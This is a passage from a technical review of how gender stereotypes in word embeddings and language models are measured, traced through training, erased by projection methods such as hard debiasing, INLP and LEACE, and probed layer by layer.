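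Most of the influential articles made intuitive sense. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association between men and science, as did "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list almost entirely of men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. This supports the idea that indirect evidence matters, and may help explain why a simpler method based on PMI counts was much worse at finding influential documents. On Simple English Wikipedia, deleting the simpler method's ten highest-ranked documents lowered the effect size by 4%, while deleting the ten chosen by Brunet and colleagues' method lowered it by 40%.

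Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the WEAT lists. A few documents can move the vector of a rare word a long way, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as a common one in the same list. So 0.07% of the articles could have a large effect on the score without containing most of the newspaper's stereotypes. The experiment shows that the text causes the score, but also that someone could manipulate the score with a small, well-chosen change to the text.

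### When the association appears during training

Researchers can also track an association over time by measuring checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) did this with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. They trained it on 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia and studied the vectors in its input table.

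During training, information about gender gradually became concentrated in one of the numbers that make up each word's vector. Which number best indicated gender kept changing for roughly the first 30% of the first pass through the training text, then stayed the same. After about four passes, this number alone could separate male from female words with around 90% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the whole vector. It mainly distinguished female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the vector.

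The gender scores of 54 occupations grew fastest in the first half of the first pass. "Nurse" developed a female score earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because it occurred 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. At first, an occupation's frequency predicted its score best, which could partly be the frequency distortion that Valentini and colleagues found. Later, the difference between the occupation's PMI with male words and with female words became more important. The correlation between the scores and US employment statistics rose to about 0.4, though the text was the network's only source of information about employment.

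Transformers do not fully repeat this pattern. In his doctoral thesis, *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026) ran some of the tests on BERT and on a small model from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Neither had a single dominant number for gender, and a classifier needed up to 10% of the numbers in each vector to reach high accuracy. He also compared the occupations' scores in the input table with their scores in the final layer. During training, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.57 for Pythia and fell from 0.55 to 0.34 for BERT. It is hard to say why, because the two models differ in training text, vocabulary and design.

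Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from Pythia and newer OLMo models. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotyped preferences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The untrained model preferred the more stereotyping sentence in 46% of CrowS-Pairs items. That share rose to 56% by step 10,000 and 58% by step 20,000.

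General language ability rises at the same time, so the timing alone does not show what the model learned the stereotypes from. Comparing test items gives better evidence. For each item, Yahia and colleagues again used PMI to calculate how much more strongly the stereotyped wording was associated with the social group in a sample of the training text. The model tended to prefer the stereotyped wording more strongly on items where this difference was larger, even after controls for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training but consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards, about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pre-training.

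Models trained on the same text can still learn different stereotypes. Across ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.4. That category has only 72 items, so the larger range amounts to 14 sentence pairs. Removing Reddit from the training text brought gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

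After pre-training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Yahia and colleagues found that this post-training changed stereotyped preferences only slightly. But Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a clear shift toward female characters when OLMo 3 wrote stories about invented people with a given occupation. Each successive stage of post-training made the model more likely to make the person a woman. It overrepresented women relative to the US workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations.

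These results are compatible because a model can write about more women in every occupation and still rank the occupations in much the same order. Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first OLMo model. Its final version overrepresented women in most occupations, but the increase was smallest in manual work.

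## Removing a gender direction and checking what remains

Brunet and colleagues weakened a stereotype by deleting articles and retraining. People who have only the finished vectors must edit those instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, hard debiasing, in the same 2016 paper as the gender direction g.

### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing preserves factual gender, so it first needs a list of words that should keep their gender. The researchers used dictionary definitions to choose 218 such words, then trained a linear classifier on this list to extend it to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full Google News set. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. "Rabbi", for example, usually refers to a man, but some congregations have women rabbis.

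The next step, neutralising, removes the component along g from every word that is not on the list and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

"Nurse" then has a projection of exactly 0. A neutralised word can still be closer to one word of a gendered pair than to the other, because the two differ in more than gender. "Babysit", for instance, is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The last step, equalising, therefore makes the words in each pair identical apart from g. If μ is the average of the two vectors and ν is the part of μ outside g, the new vectors are

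ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, the first of which is gender. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8), "grandfather" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "babysit", after neutralising, is (0, 1). The cosine of "babysit" is 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0.6 with "grandfather". The average of the pair is (−0.1, 0.7), and removing its gender component gives ν = (0, 0.7). The square root is then √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71. Equalising moves the pair to (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7), so "babysit" now has a cosine of 0.7 with both.

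Equalising also destroys useful differences. English speakers "grandfather a regulation" but never "grandmother" one, and the equalised vectors no longer reflect this. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version, which looks for a matrix T that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

Here W contains all word vectors and N only the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes to the dot products between words, the second penalises any gender component left in the neutral vectors, and λ sets the balance between the two.

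After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the 150 highest-scoring word pairs to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points. Soft debiasing removed less of the stereotyping.

Much of this improvement follows from the definitions. Once the method has equalised "she" and "he", they differ only along g, and two neutralised words never differ along g. Any pair of neutralised words therefore scores 0 in the pair search, even if their vectors contain other traces of gender.

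*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) separates gender information from the rest of each vector during training instead. Its method, GN-GloVe, adds terms to GloVe's objective that push male and female seed words apart in the last number of each vector and keep the remaining numbers of neutral words at right angles to the gender direction. A user can then drop the last number. But as *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) points out, the method requires training from scratch, so it cannot repair existing vectors.

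### Recovering the old bias

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested both methods without relying on the gender direction in the edited vectors. They labelled words as male or female by their projection onto that direction in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then tried to recover these labels from the edited vectors in three ways.

First, they used a clustering algorithm to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by closeness, without giving it the labels. Second, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had been male, and correlated this with the word's original projection. Third, they trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 labelled words and tested it on 4,000 others.

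| Test | Hard debiasing: before | after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

They also repeated three WEAT tests with first names as the gendered words. The associations with career, mathematics and science remained significant in both sets of vectors, although the science result was borderline after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

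Three invented vectors show how this can happen. The first number is again gender, with female positive:

- nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist = (0.5, 0.8, 0.33)
- engineer = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

"Nurse" has a cosine of 0.94 with "receptionist" and −0.36 with "engineer". Deleting the first number from each vector and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0) for "nurse", (0, 0.92, 0.38) for "receptionist" and (0, 0, 1) for "engineer". All three words are now neutral by the 2016 definition, but "nurse" still has a cosine of 0.92 with "receptionist". Its cosine with "engineer" is 0. Someone who knows that "nurse" was on the female side can therefore guess correctly that "receptionist" was too. Deleting one direction leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged, so words that were grouped together stay grouped.

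Whether the remaining grouping is a bias is open to argument. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. A classifier could recover the old labels by recognising topics such as science or childcare, and no editing method should make "chemist" and "physics" unrelated. Gonen and Goldberg answer that a CV-screening system could discriminate by learning to favour words from the formerly male group. Their tests show that enough of the grouping remains for such a system to learn it, but they cannot separate the part that comes from gender from the part that comes from subject matter.

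The amount of gender bias that remains also varies between sets of word vectors. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the clustering test and found that hard debiasing lowered the match between the clusters and the words' original gender bias to 68.1% for GloVe and 79.8% for word2vec. They suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they duplicated the sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman".

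Their solution is to delete one more direction before hard debiasing. They try the main directions of variation in turn and choose the one whose removal lowers the clustering match most. The match fell to 59.5% for GloVe and 56.7% for word2vec, where chance is 50%. But the method uses this same test to choose the direction, so a good score is weak evidence that the bias is gone. On the WEAT test of career and family, the effect size fell only from 1.81 to 1.53, compared with 1.55 after hard debiasing alone.

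### Repeated projection

Later researchers tried to prevent any classifier of a given type from predicting gender from the vectors, rather than deleting a direction chosen in advance. They call this concept erasure. They began with linear classifiers, which compute w · x + b for a vector x and classify it by whether the result is positive.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, works in rounds. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict gender, then delete the direction of its weights from every vector:

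x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

Since w · x′ is always 0, this classifier is useless. The researchers train a new one on the edited vectors, delete its direction too, and continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each round is guaranteed to disable only the classifier it just found, so they have to train another to check the overall result.

On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Learned directions were much more effective than hand-picked ones. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man". After INLP, the three WEAT associations were no longer significant.

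INLP also stopped the type of curved-boundary classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used from recovering gender, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. The neighbour correlation for occupations fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining correlation may not be due to gender bias, since "chemist" may still have neighbours that leaned male before INLP simply because they are other science words.

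### One direction is enough for linear classifiers

The 2020 paper concluded that gender in word vectors occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, overturned this for linear classifiers. Their method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that may delete only k directions:

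min over θ, max over P: Σₙ loss(yₙ, θ · P xₙ)

The classifier adjusts its parameters θ to predict the gender labels yₙ, while the projection changes to maximize the classifier's errors. The researchers have no exact solution for classification, so they alternate small updates to the classifier and the projection, which works well in practice.

Deleting one dimension from the GloVe vectors with R-LACE reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50%, or chance. With INLP, accuracy was still above chance after 20 dimensions had been deleted. Deleting up to ten principal components of the gendered word pairs, as in hard debiasing, made no significant difference to accuracy. But nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

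*LEACE* (2023) explains why removing one direction is enough. It proves that linear classifiers cannot improve on a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's mean, so if male and female words have the same mean, they also get the same average output. With the usual training losses, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. If the means differ, a classifier can do better than a constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

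This also explains why hard debiasing fails in the three-word example. Deleting the gender axis leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" with a mean of (0, 0.96, 0.19) and "engineer" at (0, 0, 1). The means are still far apart, so a linear classifier can still separate the groups.

The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal with a formula instead of a search. For two groups, the formula reduces to

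x′ = x − δ · (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where δ is the difference between the two group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Every vector moves only along δ. Among all edits of this linear kind that satisfy the equal-means condition, LEACE changes the vectors least, as measured by average squared distance.

INLP, by contrast, removes the direction that best predicts gender. This is generally not δ, so some gender information remains for the next round to remove. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection based on the group means prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing words' neighbours less.

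LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the loss that training minimises, but gender may still be recoverable. Suppose two female words lie at −1 and 1 on a line and two male words at 0. Both means are 0, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the positions separates the groups perfectly. Even the linear rule "female if above 0.5" gets three of the four words right, which is possible because the guarantee covers loss and not accuracy. The means are also guaranteed to be equal only for the data used to calculate them, and may differ in new text.

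### Erasing gender from biographies

Bias in Bios provides a test with a practical task. Researchers run each biography through BERT, erase gender from the resulting vector and train or adjust an occupation classifier. For each occupation y they then calculate

gap(y) = P(correct | woman, y) − P(correct | man, y)

and combine the 28 gaps into one number by taking the root mean square. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues compared INLP with R-LACE on vectors from BERT without further training:

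| Vectors | Gender accuracy (linear) | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.5% | 30.0% | – |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers while barely reducing occupation accuracy, but about three quarters of the gap remained. The gap therefore doesn't depend only on whether a linear classifier can detect gender. The researchers also tried a common alternative, training BERT itself against a gender classifier, but new classifiers still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

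With LEACE, the gap first fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The equal-means guarantee does not prevent this because it applies only to the means of all men and all women in the data. Female and male nurses can still have different means, and an occupation classifier can use that difference.

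### Nonlinear erasure and its price

To prevent every classifier from recovering gender, a method has to give male and female vectors the same distribution, not just the same mean. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that doing this without destroying other information is computationally infeasible in general, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, approach the goal with a method called LEOPARD. It searches for a projection that minimises

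average k(x, x′) between women + average k(x, x′) between men − 2 × average k(x, x′) across the groups

The function k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the vectors for men and women form separate clusters anywhere, pairs within a group are closer than pairs across groups, and the sum is positive. For complete distributions, the sum is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Applying LEACE and then LEOPARD gave the best results.

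On GloVe, keeping 125 dimensions lowered the accuracy of a nonlinear gender classifier to 51.8%, but it also lowered the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings from 0.70 to 0.64. Removing gender information degraded the representations much more on Bias in Bios. The table includes two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy (nonlinear) | Occupation accuracy |
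|---|---|---|
| Original BERT vectors | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 of 768 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

These gender accuracies depend on the classifiers that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained, and other classifiers may recover more gender information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried several types of nonlinear classifier and reported results from the most successful. The older erasure methods they tested included FaRM and KRaM but not LEOPARD. The best of these left gender accuracy 8 percentage points above chance on ordinary BERT vectors and 14 points above chance on BERT vectors fine-tuned for the occupation task.

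Obliviator uses a series of small networks, each trained to further reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and gender while preserving other information. Measuring how accurately gender and occupation can be predicted after every step shows how much occupation accuracy is lost as gender is erased. Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance level. The loss in occupation accuracy was similar for BERT and GPT-2 but lower for vectors from a small Llama 3.2 model. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the loss was only mild, provided that Obliviator could use the occupation labels during erasure.

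Akbari and colleagues conclude that usefulness is lost partly because of how a particular model entangles gender with occupation, and not only because the two are linked in the world. The comparison supports this, since all the models processed the same biographies.

### What to delete along with gender

When occupation and gender are correlated, erasing gender completely from the vectors must cause some errors about occupation, even with an ideal model. Knowing a person's occupation allows a better guess at their gender, so vectors that contained everyone's correct occupation would still reveal something about gender.

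The three-word example shows an extreme case. Deleting the gender axis still left a difference of (0, 0.96, −0.81) between the means of the female and male words. Deleting this direction as well leaves a single axis, with "nurse" at 0.64, "engineer" at 0.77 and "receptionist" at 0.89. The means are now equal, but "engineer" lies between the other two words, and the vectors have lost most of what distinguished engineering from nursing. Real vectors suffer the same kind of damage, but less of it, because they have hundreds of dimensions in which to store such differences.

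*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested how erasing a concept affects other variables. In a controlled experiment, it gradually strengthened the link between the concept and one of those variables. Classifiers stayed at chance on the erased concept throughout. The unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the linked one became harder to recover as the link grew, because preserving all of it would have brought back information about the concept.

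Researchers therefore have to decide how much gender-related information to remove. Hard debiasing deletes only g and keeps everything correlated with it, including legitimate similarities and the stereotyped groups that Gonen and Goldberg found. It also uses a word list to preserve gender in words where it is factual, such as "mother" and "king". Wang and colleagues tested a version without the list, which neutralises those words too. Its accuracy on meaning-based analogies was 78.6%, compared with 80.3% for normal hard debiasing and 80.5% for the original GloVe vectors. Full erasure goes further than hard debiasing and removes whatever helps to predict gender, whether or not it is a stereotype.

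When a model is used for a specific task, researchers can be more selective about what they remove. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) split a model's final vectors into components, for example 20, and estimate how much each one matters for predicting gender and for predicting occupation. They then delete those with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance. A component that is very important for both can stay, along with the gender information it contains.

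In a variant of INLP, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues train the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. Because everyone in that round has the same job, the classifier cannot use the fact that nurses are more often women. It has to rely on what distinguishes women from men within that job, and INLP removes that information. On Bias in Bios with BERT, this variant roughly halved the gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, while occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The variant requires an occupation label for every training example, which general-purpose word vectors do not have.

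## Reading stereotypes from a transformer's layers with probes

WEAT and hard debiasing assume that "nurse" has a single vector, but a transformer computes a new one at every layer and in every sentence. Researchers looking for a stereotype in these vectors have to choose which sentences, layer and word position to measure, and the results depend heavily on these choices.

### Association tests for sentences

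*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT by placing each test word in short sentences that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". The resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) reduces each sentence to one vector and applies the WEAT formulas to those vectors. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) used the test word's own vector instead, which reduces the influence of the rest of the sentence.

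Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the artificial sentences with Reddit comments from 2014. If each of the four WEAT lists has five words and each word appears in only two comments, there are already 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose one comment per word. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) therefore draws 10,000 random combinations, computes the WEAT effect size dᵢ for each, and takes a weighted average:

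combined effect size = Σᵢ vᵢ dᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here Vᵢ is the variance within one combination and σ² is the variance between combinations, so noisier combinations count for less.

The table compares the two methods on a gender stereotype and on a harmless association that nearly everyone shares. ELMo is a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, and GPT is the predecessor of GPT-2. The two studies used different versions of BERT.

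| Model | Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant: SEAT | CEAT | Men with career, women with family: SEAT | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.42 | 1.40 | −0.38 | 1.27 |
| GPT | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | – | 0.14 | – | 0.36 |

Averaged GloVe vectors had a SEAT effect size of 1.74 for career and family. The three newer models showed no significant association on SEAT, but ELMo and BERT showed a large one on CEAT. CEAT results also depended on which comments were used. BERT's effect size was 0.92 with randomly drawn comments, but 0.41 when Guo and Caliskan used the same set of comments for every model.

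SEAT also gave inconsistent results for similar stereotypes. On BERT, the test for associating mathematics with men and arts with women gave a p-value of 0.00001, but replacing mathematics with science gave 0.14. May and colleagues suggest that the template sentences may be less neutral than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. They warn that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot show that a model has none. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) later found that SEAT also gave erratic results on BERT when the templates contained more context.

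Guo and Caliskan's conclusion that GPT-2 was the least biased of their four models is doubtful, because CEAT did poorly on harmless associations in the same model. It barely detected that flowers are more pleasant than insects, and it rated weapons as more pleasant than musical instruments (−0.27), so it could easily have missed stereotypes too. Guo and Caliskan suggest that GPT-2's vectors depend so strongly on context that general associations fade. Another possible reason is that they measured the top layer, which GPT-2 uses to predict the next word, so the vector at "nurse" may contain more about the words likely to follow than about nurses.

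The p-values do not help much either. Most are below 10⁻³⁰, largely because CEAT uses 10,000 combinations of the same few words. One effect size of only 0.02 had a p-value below 10⁻⁷.

### Two kinds of gender in one vector

Context also makes a gender signal harder to interpret. When a model processes the whole sentence "The nurse forgot his keys", its representation of "nurse" can contain both the stereotype about nurses and the fact that this nurse is a man.

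In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied ELMo, which processes text in both directions. They swapped the gender of the gendered words in 400 sentences and calculated how the vectors of the occupation words changed. Two principal components of these changes stood out, compared with one in GloVe. The first separated male from female contexts, and the second separated occupations such as "lawyer" and "developer" from occupations such as "nurse" and "cashier".

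Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word, in sentences such as "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. They conclude that ELMo represents male gender more accurately. But the test set had only 62 sentences plus their gender-swapped copies, so the gap is about nine sentences.

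ELMo's stereotypes also affected how well systems worked out which person a pronoun refers to. On the WinoBias sentences that offer no grammatical clues, a system using ELMo scored 29.6 points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it did not. The gap was 26.6 points for a similar system with only GloVe vectors. Retraining the ELMo system with added gender-swapped text reduced its gap to 1.0 point. Averaging each test sentence's vectors with those of its gender-swapped copy still left a gap of at least 11 points.

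A classifier that predicts gender from a transformer's representation of "nurse" may be detecting a nearby pronoun instead of a stereotype. In GPT-2, only an earlier word such as "he" or "Mary" can cause this problem.

### How to probe a layer

Zhao and colleagues' classifier is an example of a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layers GPT-2 makes the stereotypical gender of occupations easy to read. The researcher writes sentences such as "The nurse said that" and labels each occupation as stereotypically female or male. The model then processes the sentences with its weights frozen, while the researcher saves the vector h at the occupation word after every layer. For each layer, the researcher trains a separate classifier, usually a linear one:

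P(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Only w and b change during this training. The last step is to measure each classifier's accuracy on new examples and compare the layers.

If the label belongs to a whole sentence, the researcher also has to combine the vectors at all positions into one, for example by averaging them, and this choice can affect the result. *It's How You Ask* (2026) applied linear probes to averaged vectors from Meta's 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The probes distinguished language features associated with women from those associated with men with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5. Their highest accuracy for the gender of the name in the sign-off was 71.7%, also at layer 5. But a name takes up only a few tokens, so averaging over the whole text could hide information that is easy to read at the name itself.

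The labels can also cause problems. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) trains probes to distinguish correct from stereotyped answers to questions from a multilingual version of BBQ. The scenes contain evidence against the stereotype, so the stereotyped answer is always wrong, and a probe could succeed by detecting wrong answers in general. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) instead took its labels from the models' own answers, which left very few stereotyped examples for the models that did well on the test.

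A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes several: always guessing the most common label, probing static word embeddings, and probing a copy of the network with random weights. Probes often do surprisingly well on random networks, whose vectors still carry information about the input words.

### Does the probe learn the task itself?

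High accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. With enough training data, a powerful classifier can learn any task from vectors that preserve the original sentence, even if the model has performed none of the processing the task requires.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has memorised its labels. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A coin toss might give "nurse" the label A and "engineer" the label B, for example. Since the labels have no meaning, a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

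They tested this by probing ELMo for parts of speech. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Dropout, a common way to keep neural networks from memorising their training data, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

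Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe without showing that the layer represents parts of speech better. Easier word recognition could likewise make an early layer seem to encode a stereotype. Testing the probe on occupations absent from its training data guards against memorisation.

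Not everyone accepts that probes should be simple. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. They propose comparing this amount with what remains after a control function c has simplified the vectors:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property z. Later work found this criterion almost equivalent to selectivity. Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This description length reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. Control tasks are harder to design for sentences than for single words, as Belinkov notes, which matters for tests such as StereoSet.

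None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a given property was useless. Probes could still read the property from the networks' vectors well above chance, even when the property was random noise in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also notes that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses.

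A successful probe with good controls therefore supports only the claim that a classifier of this type can easily extract the stereotype from this layer, for words and sentences like those in the test. A failed probe supports even less, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to find it.

### Ranking attention heads by Shapley value

Researchers can also use probes to compare components within a model. In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) trained shallow classifiers on six frozen models to recognise stereotyped sentences. The models were BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and two sizes each of Google's T5 and Flan-T5. They then examined how much each attention head contributed to the classifier's accuracy.

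Switching off one head at a time can miss heads that do the same job. Ma and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among players. They start with all heads masked, switch them on one by one in random order, and record how much each head raises the accuracy v when it joins:

Shapley value of head i = average over orders of [v(earlier heads and i) − v(earlier heads)]

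Suppose accuracy is 50% with two heads off and 70% with either or both on. Switching off one head changes nothing if the other stays on. But when the heads are switched on one at a time, the first adds 20 points and the second adds none. Averaged over both orders, each head has a Shapley value of 10 points. Real models have too many possible orders to try them all, so Ma and colleagues sampled 250.

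They used StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and a new collection, ImplicitStereo, which they generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand. They had noticed that the existing collections often mix stereotypes with negative sentiment, so a classifier could succeed by recognising insults.

The most important heads were usually in the upper layers, such as layers 9 to 12 of BERT. Removing heads in order of their Shapley values suggested that the top 15% to 30% accounted for most of the model's ability to detect stereotypes. But rankings of the same model's heads from different datasets agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.42. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the sampling procedure and to heads with similar functions. But they also report that BERT's results were stable across random seeds and sample sizes, so the datasets may be testing different things. Removing the heads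 ranked highest on one dataset also lowered accuracy on the others, which supports the idea of a shared set of heads.

Recognising a stereotype is not the same as preferring it. A model could detect stereotyped sentences perfectly without ever favouring them. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested the models' preferences with the three StereoSet scores:

- The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotyped option to the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
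- The language modelling score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to an unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The combined score, iCAT, is the language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50.

Removing the heads that contributed most to detection improved the iCAT score of all six models. In T5-base, removing 62 of the encoder's 144 heads raised the iCAT score by 3.09 points and brought the stereotype score within 0.11 of 50. This is evidence that some of the heads affect the model's preferences. But the researchers chose this number of heads by looking at the same scores, which may exaggerate the improvement. Removing heads also lowered performance on some other tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.6% to 67.2% on the smallest such test.

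### When the probe fails but the stereotype remains

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) extended this approach to two decoder-only models, GPT-2 Small and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. In the thesis, "neuron" means a single number in a component's output, not a feed-forward neuron.

The first experiment looked for individual numbers in GPT-2 that respond to stereotypes. For each StereoSet item, D'Souza compared the activations a for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated words:

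score = 0.5 × a(stereotyped) / a(anti-stereotyped) + 0.5 × a(stereotyped) / a(unrelated)

The highest score was over 700,000, in the feed-forward output of layer 7. A ratio can become this large simply because its denominator is close to zero. For example, an activation of 0.3 for the stereotyped word and 0.000001 for the anti-stereotyped word gives a ratio of 300,000, even though 0.3 may be an ordinary activation. Averaging the ratios does not solve the problem, since one extreme value can dominate the average.

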